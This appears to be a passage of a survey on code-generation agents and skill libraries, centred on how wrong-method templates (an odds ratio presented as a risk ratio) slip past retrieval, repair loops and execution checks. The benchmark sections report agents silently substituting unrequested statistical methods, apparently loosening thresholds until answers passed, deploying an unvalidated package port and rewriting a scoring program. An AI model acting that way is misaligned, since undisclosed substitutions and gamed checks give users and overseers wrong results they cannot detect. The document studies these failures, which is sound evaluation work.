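For agents that choose skills by name and description, the wording is the easiest thing to change. *Skill++* proposes rewriting the name and description of each new skill as it enters the library. The method finds the earlier skill with the most similar name and description, and a language model reads passages from the bodies of both skills. The model then writes a description of at most 220 characters that starts with what the older skill lacks and includes only claims that the new skill's body supports. If the new name overlaps with an older one, the model also makes the new name more specific.

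Skill++ also adds a clause to a skill's description that begins "Does not cover". To choose what the clause should exclude, it has a language model write sample requests for every skill, then looks for up to three earlier skills that might match the same requests. This can pair skills whose descriptions share few words, as in the constructed example of the odds-ratio and risk-ratio scripts. An odds-ratio skill's description might then read "Computes an odds ratio from a two-by-two table. Does not cover risk ratios."

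The main test used 198 programming requests, each needing three to five skills, while the library grew from 27 to 731 skills. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose five skills per request from names and descriptions. With the original wording, its choices included every required skill for 36.4% of requests at the final library size. With the rewritten wording the figure was 76.3%. The number of required skills it missed fell from 200 to 62:

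| Why the required skill was missing | Original wording | Rewritten wording |
|---|---|---|
| A similar new skill took its place | 92 | 13 |
| Generic or redundant skills filled the list | 83 | 40 |
| Other reasons | 25 | 9 |

The error in the top row, which leads to wrong-method templates, nearly disappeared. The contrast with the nearest neighbour contributed most. Without it, the share of requests with every required skill fell from 76.3% to 56.6%. Stronger models gained less because they could already use the original wording more effectively. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went from 76.8% to 88.4%.

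These skills were mostly guides to Python libraries, such as the plotting library matplotlib, and they differ from one another more than two ratios do. Better selection also improved the finished code only slightly. In a 150-task test in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share of tasks for which GPT-5.6 Luna named every required skill rose from 33.3% to 77.3%, but the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose by only 4.0 percentage points. The model could apparently write much of this code without the right guide.

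Skill++ does not revise older entries. If a vaguely described odds-ratio skill is already in the library when a risk-ratio skill is added, only the new skill gets a precise description, and the older one still appears to fit requests for either ratio. The language model also receives at most 1,600 characters of the new skill and 1,200 of the old one, so it cannot detect a denominator outside those passages, just as the rerankers with truncated input could not.

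### Retrieving only when the model seems unsure

An agent can avoid a wrong template by writing the code without searching for an example. *SRACG* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for the first character in a text that occurs only once. The language model solved this correctly on its own. After it received an example that finds the first *repeated* character, it reversed one condition in the example, and the new function returned the first character of any text. For "swiss", the adapted function returns "s" instead of "w". The example had the same input and the same type of output as the request, and the adapted code ran.

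SRACG retrieves an example only when the model's estimated confidence is low. For each request, the model writes 100 candidate programs and a set of tests, and the system runs every program on every test. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed. A group of 60 programs that all pass the same 80 tests scores 4,800. The highest group score is the confidence estimate for that request. The system retrieves examples for the third of requests with the lowest estimates, and the model handles the rest without retrieved examples.

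| Method, HumanEval+ | GPT-3.5-Turbo | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 59.8% | 82.8% |
| Top example for every request | 56.2% | 80.2% |
| SRACG without the confidence step | 62.4% | 82.1% |
| SRACG | 66.9% | 86.0% |

The percentages are the share of correct programs on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. Adding an example to every request made both models worse. Even with SRACG's better choice of examples, DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse than with no retrieval until the confidence step was added. Both models are old, and a current one would probably need examples for fewer of these exercises.

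The system declines to use an example when the model's own drafts agree, and it decides this before looking at any example. This should protect textbook statistics well, because a model that reliably writes the risk ratio will never see the odds-ratio template. It does not protect the specialised methods for which people build template libraries, because the model's drafts for those methods disagree and the system then searches for an example.

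SRACG then filters the examples by how closely they resemble the model's most frequent draft. It compares counts of syntactic elements, such as function calls, and the order of statements, such as assignments and loops. An odds-ratio script and a risk-ratio script would be almost identical on both measures. The filter might even favor an example that uses the wrong method over one that uses the right method, if the wrong one is closer in style to the draft.

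### Refusing examples that do not fit

Checking whether the retrieved material is adequate for the request seems more direct. In 2024 researchers made this a benchmark task called answerability, in which a model judges whether the retrieved library functions make it possible to write the requested code. This check would in principle catch a wrong method, because an odds-ratio function does not compute a risk ratio, but its success in practice depends on the cases the detector has learned from. Researchers studying question answering have found that models trained to reject random passages can fail almost completely on irrelevant passages that closely resemble the question.

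The simplest rule is to decline when the best search score falls below a threshold. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tested this rule on searches for useful files in code repositories. On naturally occurring cases with no useful file, it improved none of the three search methods. With one embedding model, it correctly declined in 94.0% of those cases but accepted only 37.7% of the searches where a useful file existed. Wrong-method templates would be even harder for the rule to handle, because they can outscore the right script, as in the constructed example of the nine keywords. A threshold between the two scores would then reject the right script and keep the wrong one.

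In addition to applying the threshold, *SkillBrowser* (2026) declines if every skill violates a constraint on inputs or interaction, or if every candidate it returns lacks a required capability. The input constraint would not stop an odds-ratio skill from being used for a risk ratio, since both take the same four counts. The capability check could, if it lists "risk ratio" and not something like "effect size for two groups".

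*Learning When to Remember* (2026) describes a coding agent with a separate step for deciding whether each retrieved memory should enter the prompt. When the researchers removed the option to decline, the rate of wrongly inserted items rose from 0.0% to 17.5%. They count these insertions separately from wrong final answers because a bad item in the prompt can influence every later step without showing in the output. It could be useful for developers of template libraries to record the same rate.

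### Comparing programs written with and without an example

In *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs*, Seddik, Seddik and colleagues (2026) describe a system that decides whether to use a retrieved example after generating code with and without one. They split 115,000 Python functions into nested blocks and store them as a graph, so that a search can return a whole function or only a relevant part. For each request, the model writes one program without retrieval and several with examples from different searches. The system discards programs that do not parse or that crash, then picks the one whose embedding is closest to the request's.

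Five open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters solved an average of 49.0% of HumanEval problems without retrieval and 55.0% with the best single search. Choosing among the candidate programs raised this to 59.8%. Choosing a correct program whenever there was one would have raised it to 69.8%, so the system had a correct program but picked a wrong one for about one problem in ten. Stronger models gained almost nothing from retrieval. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 96.3% of the problems without it, and every form of retrieval lowered that by 1.2 to 1.8 points.

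Results on MBPP also varied by topic. Retrieval worsened results in string processing and data structures, where Seddik and colleagues suspect that templates that almost fit the task drew the models away from the exact specification. Choosing among candidate programs recovered much of the loss. In mathematics, optimisation and algorithms, however, the chosen programs were worse than those from the graph search alone. The researchers suggest that the selection favours programs that look plausible, whether or not their mathematics is right.

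A script adapted from a wrong-method template would easily pass this selection. It runs, and if its result is named "risk_ratio", its embedding will be close to the request's, because embeddings of code depend heavily on names. The procedure does not favour the program written without retrieval, even though that program may well be correct.

The procedure never compares the candidates' outputs, which would differ on the constructed example's data (2.00 and 2.67). CodeRefuser, the system in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026), samples several programs, groups them by their outputs on generated tests, and in one mode declines the task if no group holds a large enough share of the samples. If every sample started from the same odds-ratio template, they would probably agree on 2.67 and the system would accept it. If half of them were written without the template,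 two groups of similar size could form, and any threshold above one half would make the system decline. Neither study tried this combination. It would require generating several extra programs per request, and it would work only where the model can produce the right method without a template.

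## What the model keeps and what it changes when it adapts an example

After the search step, the model turns the template into a script for the user's data. Most of the edits are routine, such as changing a file or column name. A model can make every routine edit correctly and still keep the template's method.

### An odds-ratio script under a new name

The code below illustrates this with the constructed example; no real system wrote it. Suppose the library holds this odds-ratio template:

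```python
import pandas as pd

def odds_ratio(path):
    df = pd.read_csv(path)
    drug = df[df["arm"] == "drug"]
    placebo = df[df["arm"] == "placebo"]
    a = (drug["died"] == 1).sum()
    b = (drug["died"] == 0).sum()
    c = (placebo["died"] == 1).sum()
    d = (placebo["died"] == 0).sum()
    return {"odds_ratio": (a / b) / (c / d)}

print(odds_ratio("trial.csv"))
```

The user wants the risk ratio for "patients.csv", which has columns named "group" and "event", and asks for the result under the key "risk_ratio". The model adapts the template as follows:

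```python
import pandas as pd

def risk_ratio(path):
    df = pd.read_csv(path)
    treated = df[df["group"] == "treated"]
    control = df[df["group"] == "control"]
    a = (treated["event"] == 1).sum()
    b = (treated["event"] == 0).sum()
    c = (control["event"] == 1).sum()
    d = (control["event"] == 0).sum()
    return {"risk_ratio": (a / b) / (c / d)}

print(risk_ratio("patients.csv"))
```

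Because b and d leave out the people who had the event, the return line should be:

```python
    return {"risk_ratio": (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d))}
```

The adapted script reports 2.67 as the risk ratio when the answer is 2.00. To see why the model might miss this one line, consider what would happen if it left each part of the template unchanged:

| Part left unchanged | Consequence |
|---|---|
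| File name | Python stops because it cannot find the file |
| Column names | Python stops because the columns do not exist |
| Group labels | All four counts are zero, so there is no usable ratio |
| Function name | The script works under a name that does not fit the request |
| Output key | The script works, but a program looking for "risk_ratio" finds nothing |
| Formula | The script works and prints a plausible number |

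The first three mistakes produce an error message or an obviously broken result, and the agent gets another attempt. The function name and output key come from the wording of the request, but the formula does not. The term "risk ratio" doesn't specify a denominator, and Python runs without an error whether the code divides by b or by a + b. To correct the line, the model has to recognise a/b as an odds and then depart from the example, which some prompts discourage, including those of CodeScientist and AgentAda.

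The new labels also make the old method harder to recognize. In the template, only the name "odds_ratio" indicated what the formula computes. The adapted script does not contain the word "odds", and its single-letter variables do not identify the formula either. Wang and colleagues, who developed SRACG, call this kind of adaptation "surface-level mimicry".

A model may also correct only part of the method. A fuller template would include a confidence interval, calculated with the standard error for an odds ratio. If the model corrects the ratio but leaves the standard error unchanged, the script reports the correct ratio of 2.00 with an interval of 1.06 to 3.76 instead of 1.26 to 3.17. A test that compares only the ratio with a known answer would accept this script.

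A strong current model would probably correct both lines, but it would have less information for checking a template that computed a laboratory's own score or applied a company's definition of an active customer.

### How much models copy from the prompt

Code models tend to copy the placeholder from an unfinished example. In *Solution or Skeleton?*, Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026) gave models the first lines of a Python function and had them complete the body. Above it they placed one other function, either finished or a stub, whose body was a placeholder such as "pass" or "raise NotImplementedError". For each type of stub, the median model started the new function with the same placeholder line on 93 to 98% of tasks. When the function above was finished, the median model wrote a placeholder on only 3% of tasks. After a stub, it almost never chose a different placeholder, which suggests that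 it was copying the line and not only inferring that it was completing an exercise sheet.

A stub is much easier to copy than a formula because it has no variables and fits under any function header, while a formula has to work with the data around it. A stub also contains no solution, so the first test exposes it. These experiments recorded only the first line of each function, and none of the main models had more than 14 billion parameters. The effect disappeared when the models answered freely in a chat format, and it was far smaller in real GitHub files. Where the original function in those files had a finished body, a stub earlier in the file raised the rate of wrong placeholders from 0.5% to 7.1%. The result shows that nearby code can override the task, but the 93 to 98% figure does not estimate how often a model would keep the wrong denominator.

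Chat models can still hold on to code that is already in the conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5.2 wrote chart code for an Android app and imported components from paths that do not exist. When the user replied with the correct function names, the model changed the names but kept the false paths. Without its earlier code in the prompt, it wrote the correct paths. This is a single case, and the model had written the code itself rather than retrieved it as a template. But as in the illustration, the model changed what the user had given and left another error alone. A false path would at least cause an error when the user built the app, while a script that uses the wrong method can still run.

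Copying is often what the owner of a library wants. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes an agent that applied a skill's template for shell commands almost verbatim. Some of the copied lines handled unusual inputs correctly, and the pass rate rose. In another case, with a worse outcome, the skill ended with an instruction to commit and document the work, and the agent stopped there. Without the skill, the agent went on to validate its work, which was necessary for passing the tests. A template can therefore also lead an agent to skip checks that might have exposed the template's faults.

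### Evidence from whole programs

In *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much less copying. They tested four models on 362 self-contained puzzles from the website LeetCode and 1,427 DevEval tasks, each of which asks for a missing function in a real software project. Each prompt included the five closest examples from a collection that did not contain the answer.

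The examples did not reliably improve results on the Python puzzles. Qwen2.5-32B solved 55% of the puzzles without examples and between 52% and 57% with them, depending on the search method. The generated programs were also no more similar to the retrieved examples when the model had seen them than when it had not, as measured by CodeBLEU, a score for shared text, syntax and data flow.

So models do not simply copy whatever is in the prompt, but this test would probably miss the error in the illustration. The solution to a different puzzle contains little worth keeping, and one retained formula would barely change a similarity score for a whole program.

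On the project tasks, by contrast, examples from the same project raised the share of correct functions for Qwen2.5-32B from 15% to 37%, largely because they showed which helper functions existed and what the inputs and outputs looked like. But when the retrieved code included a function with the same name as the requested one, a model sometimes copied it as if it were the answer. This is close to a wrong-method template, because a function with the same name may do a different job. Adding each snippet's location in the project raised the success rate from 36.8% to 39.7%, but this also helped with other errors, such as calling a function without naming its module. Li and colleagues do not report how often models copied a function because of its name.

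In another experiment, they put the correct solution itself in the prompt, after rewriting it without changing what it computed. The table shows the percentage of Python puzzles that three of the models solved.

| Solution in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.5 | 86.5 | 98.6 |
| "For" and "while" loops exchanged | 69.1 | 85.1 | 97.5 |
| Variables named var0, var1 and so on | 61.9 | 63.0 | 93.1 |
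| Variables with common but unhelpful names | 56.1 | 60.5 | 85.6 |
| None | 39.8 | 38.4 | 55.2 |

The models did worse when the variable names in a correct example program were uninformative, and worse still when the names were misleading. They evidently rely on names to work out what an example does. In the odds-ratio template, replacing a/b with a name such as "treated_odds" might therefore help a model detect the mismatch, but this is an extrapolation because every example in this experiment contained the right method. All three models are also old now, and the strongest was the least affected.

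The older study by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), *An Empirical Study of Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, mostly covers even smaller models, with 126 to 350 million parameters. The researchers trained them on requests combined with retrieved code and scored the output without running it, by its similarity to a reference program. Retrieval helped all three models, with the largest gains on Python classes for the card game HearthStone, which are all built alike. In the most successful method, a separate model reduced the retrieved class to a sketch, and CodeT5 learned to turn the sketch into the requested class. This resembles retrieve-and-edit, a 2018 approach in which a model edits a retrieved program instead of writing a new one.

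With sketches, CodeT5's average BLEU score, which measures shared sequences of words, rose from 56 to 82 out of 100. The number of classes that exactly matched the reference rose from 13 to 23 out of 66. Some of the other 43 may have been correct, but a similarity score can't show whether they were. The script in the illustration would score almost perfectly against a correct risk-ratio script, because the two differ only in their denominators. The BLEU score of another model, CodeGen, fell from 50 to 9 on the same cards when a search model designed for ordinary text supplied poorly chosen examples.

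### What wrong skills do to finished tasks

Su, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, tested how distractor skills affect accuracy when the right skill is always available. Using their own SRA-Bench, the skill collection from the SkillSight test, they added zero, two, four or eight distractors from the top of two search rankings. When the prompt contained the full text of every skill, accuracy dropped sharply as distractors were added. Accuracy was more stable when the model saw only names and descriptions and opened the skills it chose. Larger models were not consistently better at handling distractors.

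Wrong templates can therefore influence the output even when the right one is also in the prompt. But the experiment does not distinguish errors caused by adopting a wrong method from errors caused by the prompt's length.

In another of their tests, which more closely resembles a tool that adapts whatever ranks first, they gave each model the top skill from a BM25 search. That skill was the right one 29.3% of the time on MedCalc, a set of questions that each require one of 55 medical calculators, and 12.0% of the time on LogicBench, a set of reasoning problems. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the score if wrong skills had made no difference. For Qwen3-4B on MedCalc, for example, it is 22.0 + 0.293 × (73.5 − 22.0), or 37.1.

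| Test | Model | No skill | Right skill | Top-ranked skill | Expected if wrong skills had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalc | Llama-3.3-70B | 53.9 | 79.7 | 59.5 | 61.5 |
| MedCalc | Qwen3-4B | 22.0 | 73.5 | 36.1 | 37.1 |
| MedCalc | Qwen3-32B | 53.9 | 83.5 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| LogicBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 60.5 | 81.1 | 66.1 | 63.0 |
| LogicBench | Qwen3-4B | 75.0 | 85.1 | 69.1 | 76.2 |
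| LogicBench | Qwen3-32B | 75.9 | 86.6 | 70.5 | 77.2 |

On MedCalc, scores rose even though most of the skills were wrong. The right calculators can account for the whole gain, and the wrong ones probably did slight harm. On LogicBench, wrong skills seem to have lowered the two Qwen models' scores by about seven points and raised Llama's by about three. These estimates assume that the questions for which BM25 found the right skill were typical of the rest, which may not be true. Many of the wrong skills were probably unrelated documents that a model could easily ignore, so the averages may understate the harm from a calculator that nearly fits.

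A model can also avoid harm by not opening a skill. When Su and colleagues let models decide whether to open one, GPT-5.4 did so for 36.6% of questions when the fifty candidates included a right skill and 3.6% when they did not. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 73.7% and 64.1%, respectively.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) saw a similar difference between agents in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. They ran 84 tasks three times each. In the hardest condition, the agents could search about 34,000 public skills, with the ones written for these tasks removed.

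| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed without skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |
| Tasks passed with general skills only | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| Runs that opened a skill | 16% | 38% | 55% |

The two weaker models did worse than they had without skills, and the researchers conclude that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant skills. The bottom row supports the point about ignoring, since Claude rarely opened a skill, but it provides no evidence that Claude would repair a wrong template after opening it. The losses are also small, at about five runs out of 252 for Kimi and two for Qwen, and could easily be due to chance.

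Claude's pass rate fell more when the right skills were mixed with distractors. It was 51.2% with only the right skills and 43.5% after Liu and colleagues added the distractors. The share of runs in which Claude opened all the right skills also fell, from 49% to 31%, so much of the loss may come from missing a useful skill rather than from following a wrong one.

In one of their examples, a gap in a template does reappear in the finished code. The task was to divide a neural network's calculations among several processes. The agent opened a skill that explained how to divide the network's weights but left out some of the communication needed between processes. The resulting code was wrong whenever there was more than one process. A trial run with a single process would presumably have looked fine, much as data with rare events would hide the odds ratio. When the agent instead began by combining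 this skill with another that it had found but not opened the first time, its code passed every test.

### Why a related but wrong skill can still help

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, enlarged the pool of available skills from 5 to 100. Designated skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of the skills used, yet the share of tasks completed rose from 36.4% to 39.3%. They conclude that an agent does not strictly need the exact skill and that related ones can provide partial support.

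This is weaker evidence that wrong skills are harmless than it first appears, because even in the pool of 100, agents used between 54% and 74% of the designated skills, usually along with many others. The steady success rate does not measure what happens when a wrong skill replaces the right one.

Jiang and colleagues also compared matched runs with and without skills, and the labels given to those runs suggest how a wrong skill could help. In 65.7% of the runs with a skill, its main contribution was a usable procedure, such as the order of setup steps or a check to perform. It supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5%. Setup failures fell from 5.3% of runs without a skill to 0.2% of runs with one, and output format errors fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the algorithm or its logic fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%. In another 10.0% of the runs with a skill, the agent misapplied or ignored its guidance.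 A language model assigned these labels, although a human check of the categories found close agreement.

An odds-ratio template could help in the same way with a risk-ratio request, by showing how to load the table, count the events and write the result in the right format. If the model would otherwise have failed at one of those steps, the user now gets a finished script instead of a visible failure, but the script may use the wrong formula. A benchmark that tests the number would count a crash and a wrong result equally as failures, but the wrong result may be worse for the user because it comes with no error message.

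A skill's resemblance to the request does not show whether it will improve or worsen the result. In *Skill or Skip?* (2026), which compares runs of the same task with and without access to skills, both helpful and harmful skills could look relevant to the task.

### The experiment that is missing

To measure the step in the illustration, researchers would keep the request, data and model the same and change only the template. One group of runs would get a template for the right method, another a template for a wrong method with the same kinds of inputs and outputs, and a third no template. The two methods would have to give different results on the data, and the researchers would score the number each run reported.

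No published study appears to do this with code templates, so nobody has measured how often a wrong template's method survives adaptation. Without that rate, we can't calculate how many wrong statistics would result from the search failures that Ding and colleagues counted.

A few studies use parts of the design. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) compares paired runs that differ only in the skill, including pairs whose two skills have similar meanings, but it scores whether the task passes its tests and how much the run costs.

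*Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) tests something close to the swap itself, using written procedures ("skills") for logic and mathematics problems. On 300 logic problems, the correct skill raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 17 percentage points, from a baseline of 57%. The same procedure under a different name raised it by 16 points, but a different procedure under the original name raised it by only 1. The skill's content evidently affected accuracy far more than its title did, so changing a template's title to "risk ratio" would probably not be enough to change the method. This is compatible with the findings on variable names, which are part of the content. However, the wrong procedure did not lower accuracy below the baseline, and a misleading version, which left room for applying a rule in the wrong direction, still raised it by 15 points. Models can apparently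 benefit from the structure of a flawed example without always repeating its flaw.

*The Regression Tax* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to calculate a centred moving average of US customs duty rates for 1939 to 1941. Without skills, it gave the correct answer, 37.708%. With any of three skill libraries installed, it answered 38.757%, although it never opened a skill and had seen only their descriptions. The answer shifted in the direction that the wording of the descriptions suggested. This is one task with one model, and no template code reached the prompt, but both answers are believable percentages and the wrong one came with no error message.

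## Why the adapted script runs, and how often running analyses use the wrong method

The risk-ratio script adapted from an odds-ratio template passes an execution check because every operation in it is legal, whichever denominator it uses.

### What the interpreter tests

An interpreter, the program that carries out code, only checks whether it can carry out each instruction. Python first reads the whole file and rejects it if the syntax is wrong, for example if a bracket is missing. The other checks happen while the script runs. Names must refer to something that exists, values must have types that suit the operation, arrays must have compatible shapes, and files must be where the script looks for them. These checks don't cover lines that the run never reaches, such as a branch for missing values when no values are missing.

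Some of these tests are also less strict than they sound. Suppose a script stores the true values 1, 2 and 3 as a row and a model's predictions, also 1, 2 and 3, as a column. If the script subtracts one from the other, NumPy, Python's standard array library, expands both into a three-by-three grid and compares every prediction with every true value, without reporting a mismatch. The average squared error comes out as 1.33 when it should be 0.

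A working template already meets nearly all these conditions. Its imports match its function calls, its loading step produces the types that later steps need, and its arrays are compatible. The model only has to connect it to a new file and new column names. Code written from scratch can fail in many more ways, and a crash at least gives the model a reason to reread what it wrote. So a template makes a script more likely to run whether or not its formula suits the request. This fits the labels Jiang and colleagues gave to agent runs, which showed that skills nearly eliminated setup failures but barely reduced errors in the algorithm.

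### Why a repair loop stops too early

A repair loop like AgentAda's stops at the first version that appears to work. With the odds-ratio template from the previous section, two error messages and an unusable ratio would lead the model to correct the file name, the column names and the group labels. The script would then print 2.67 and the loop would end. None of that feedback concerns the formula, and allowing more attempts would not help because the loop would already have ended.

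A repair loop can also introduce a wrong method that was not there at the start. Suppose the user wants a risk ratio adjusted for age, and the model correctly chooses log-binomial regression. In R, that is the first of these two lines:

```r
glm(event ~ treated + age, family = binomial(link = "log"))
glm(event ~ treated + age, family = binomial)
```

Log-binomial regression is known for failing to converge, and R may stop with the message that it found no valid set of coefficients. Deleting the link setting, as in the second line, usually removes the error but changes the model to logistic regression, so the exponentiated treatment coefficient is now an odds ratio. A statistician would instead supply starting values or switch to Poisson regression with robust standard errors. Both of these repairs also end the loop, but they still estimate a risk ratio.

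*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports similar cases from a test of agents on machine-learning papers, where some software packages would not install on the test machines. On one paper, the agent DeepSeek-V4-Flash rebuilt the failing package from source. When the paper's scoring program later ran out of memory, the agent rewrote it and compared the new version with the original. On another paper, the agent replaced a package with its own port but never validated the port, and the auditor disqualified the run. The agent got past the obstacle on both papers, but only on the first did it produce evidence that its rewritten code did the same job as the original.

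Feedback on the answer itself would help more than an error message, but it would not solve the problem. In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) gave agents 97 long biology analyses, divided into 662 subtasks, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a key. In one mode, they told the agent when an answer scored below 0.7 and let it try again, up to three attempts. Depending on the model and the software around it, agents reached 0.7 on 15 to 24% of subtasks at the first attempt and on 22 to 34% within three. These figures leave out multiple-choice subtasks, where agents tended to guess their way through the options. Agents therefore still failed most of the subtasks they had first got wrong, even after two warnings, and some of the improvement may come from loosening a threshold until the answer passed. In ordinary use, nobody has an answer key, so the agent gets no such warning.

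### Substituted methods in biology

In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 20 tasks, each based on a published biology study. An agent received the raw data, a research objective and detailed guidance on the tools, parameters, comparisons and filters to use. It had to produce the study's result files, 138 across all tasks. A file passed if it agreed with the published one closely enough to preserve its main biological meaning. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 48%.

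A language model reviewed all 260 runs and assigned each up to ten labels for what went wrong. Two of the available labels concern the method:

- "Wrong method substitution" means that the agent used a materially different method from the required one, such as another statistical approach, without permission.
- "Method misconfigured" means that the agent used the required method with materially different parameters, comparisons, reference groups or filters.

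This distinction helps identify the cause of an error, but it does not measure how much damage the error does. In the constructed example, an agent that calculates a risk ratio with the treated group as the reference has only misconfigured the method, yet it reports 0.50 instead of 2.00, which makes a harmful treatment look protective. An agent that uses Poisson regression instead of log-binomial has substituted the method, but may get nearly the same answer.

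Configuration errors were less common among the lowest-scoring runs than among runs overall. Koch and colleagues suggest that a run has to get far enough through the analysis before it can misconfigure anything. The lowest-scoring runs were about twice as likely as runs overall to stop early, and about twice as likely to get stuck repeating the same failing command. As agents get better at finishing, a larger share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that still produce a complete set of result files.

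The task instructions required agents to disclose any substitution in a methods file. This precaution takes little effort and is worth copying, although an agent can only disclose a substitution it has identified as one.

Shaked and Nagisetty provide a rate based on a sample of 150 of their 662 subtasks, for which they examined every attempt that scored below 0.7 when agents received no feedback. A language model described how each answer had gone wrong, and a clustering program grouped similar descriptions into 12 recurring types of failure in five families. The percentages are ranges across combinations of model and agent software, excluding Grok 4.3, which wrote many of its answers from memory.

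| Family of failures | Share of clustered failures |
|---|---|
| Submitting more than the subtask asked for | 37–55% |
| Using the agent's own criterion instead of the stated one | 22–34% |
| Substituting a different procedure | 10–16% |
| Using prior knowledge instead of the data | 3–15% |
| Submitting less than the subtask asked for | 4–12% |

The 10 to 16% is a share of the clustered failures, which make up only 42% of all failed attempts. Substituted procedures of the recognised types therefore account for roughly 4 to 7% of all failures. The true share is probably higher, because most of the other failures had causes too rare to form a cluster, and some of those could also be substitutions.

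The family has two members. In one, agents sorted genes by their pattern over time using handwritten rules, such as "rises then falls", when the expected result came from clustering the measured curves. In the other, agents counted significant genes using uncorrected p-values or a more permissive test. An unaffected gene has about a 5% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05, so an analysis of 20,000 unaffected genes would produce about 1,000 such values by chance. A correction for multiple testing removes most of these. Common software for this work prints the corrected and uncorrected values in neighbouring columns, so one wrong column name can cause the error.

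Other failure families also include analyses that measure the wrong quantity. Some agents tested only their own list of candidate genes, which changes the population of the analysis even if the test is correct. Others picked genes by keywords in their names when the subtask required a statistical test, which counts as submitting too much. The boundaries between the families are partly a matter of judgement. A model labelled the failures from a fixed list, and its labels were largely consistent on a second pass, but nobody compared them with a human's.

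### Seven replacements for one estimator

Social scientists often describe a method in a few sentences and leave the details to their code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce results from such descriptions. They ran seven combinations of model and agent software on 48 papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. The agents received the data, an extracted description of the methods, and the tables with every number removed, then wrote Python scripts to fill in the blanks.

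The agents filled in about 80% of the blanks on average, but their accuracy varied more. Among the coefficients that each system produced, 75 to 91% had the same sign as the original, while guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%. For the best system, GPT-5.4 in the open-source tool OpenCode, over 80% of the coefficients were within 1.96 original standard errors of the original values. The remaining coefficients also came from scripts that ran and filled in their tables, but not all of those scripts used a wrong method. Many of the largest differences came from mismatched units, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the data.

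One table shows substitution especially clearly. The original study measured how much of a punishment's effect on votes went through an intermediate variable (the mediator). One arm of its experiment gives the total effect of the punishment, and the other lets researchers estimate the direct effect at each level of the mediator. The original R code weights and combines these direct effects, then uses the result to calculate the indirect effect.

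A hypothetical example shows why the weights matter. Suppose the total effect is 0.30, and the direct effect is 0.10 at one level of the mediator and 0.25 at the other, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted direct effect is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.13, which leaves an indirect effect of 0.17. If a script skips the weights and compares the treatment coefficients of the two arms, and both levels are equally common in the second arm, the direct effect is 0.175 and the indirect effect is 0.125, which would look as normal in the table as 0.17.

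None of the seven systems implemented the original estimator:

| Model and agent software | What the script calculated instead | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | Difference between simple average effects | Agent |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex | Product of coefficients from pooled regressions | Paper |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | One pooled regression with an interaction | Paper |
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | Differences in means within rounds of the experiment | Paper |
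| GPT-5.4, mini-SWE-agent | A difference in means, for both indirect and total effects | Paper |
| GLM-5, OpenCode | Difference between the treatment coefficients of the arms | Paper |
| GLM-5, mini-SWE-agent | Two ordinary regressions on ratings | Paper |

GLM-5 in OpenCode made another error in the same table when its script put standard errors in the rows for statistical inference, which hold probabilities in the original. Standard errors and probabilities are both usually small positive decimals.

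GPT-5.4 assigned the labels in the last column by comparing each script with the original code and the paper. "Paper" means that the paper described its own code incompletely or incorrectly. The labels are hard to reconcile, since the first and sixth rows show much the same shortcut but only one is labeled the agent's fault. Human annotators audited 53 discrepancies from four papers and confirmed 49 as meaningful, but judged the attributed source correct in only 33 of those 49. When Claude attributed a matched set instead, the share blamed on agents rose from 33% to 45%. The finding that the scripts differ from the original code is well supported, but the split of blame is not.

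Papers can omit details that an analysis depends on. One table reported an F-statistic without specifying the version. Claude Code used the version its Python library supplied, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode reconstructed the version in the original Stata code and came closer to the published values. A convenient library function can thus have the same effect as a wrong-method template, even without retrieval. Another paper did not explain how the data coded political parties. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrats, when the correct code was 200, so it analyzed the wrong people even though its method may have been correct.

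### Running the wrong experiment

The RECLAIM benchmark uses 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Salunkhe and colleagues selected one published number from each paper and had four agents try to reproduce it, for 400 attempts in total. The agents were given the target number but had to work out from the paper which experiment produced it. A separate model traced the reported results back to the commands behind them and confirmed 73 reproductions.

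Another pass assigned most attempts a main outcome. In 46, the agent ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong artifact, such as a released file other than the one behind the published result. Together these are 21% of all attempts. Another 68 attempts (17%) failed visibly because the agent never launched an experiment, could not build the software, or broke down before producing any number. In 63 more, the agent reimplemented the method without checking the result against the paper.

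The auditing model also raised 134 flags for a wrong data split, scale or dataset. In these cases, the code may apply the right formula, but the result comes from a smaller test or different data than the request specified. For example, the same code can compute a mean over half the test set and return it in the same format as a mean over the full set.

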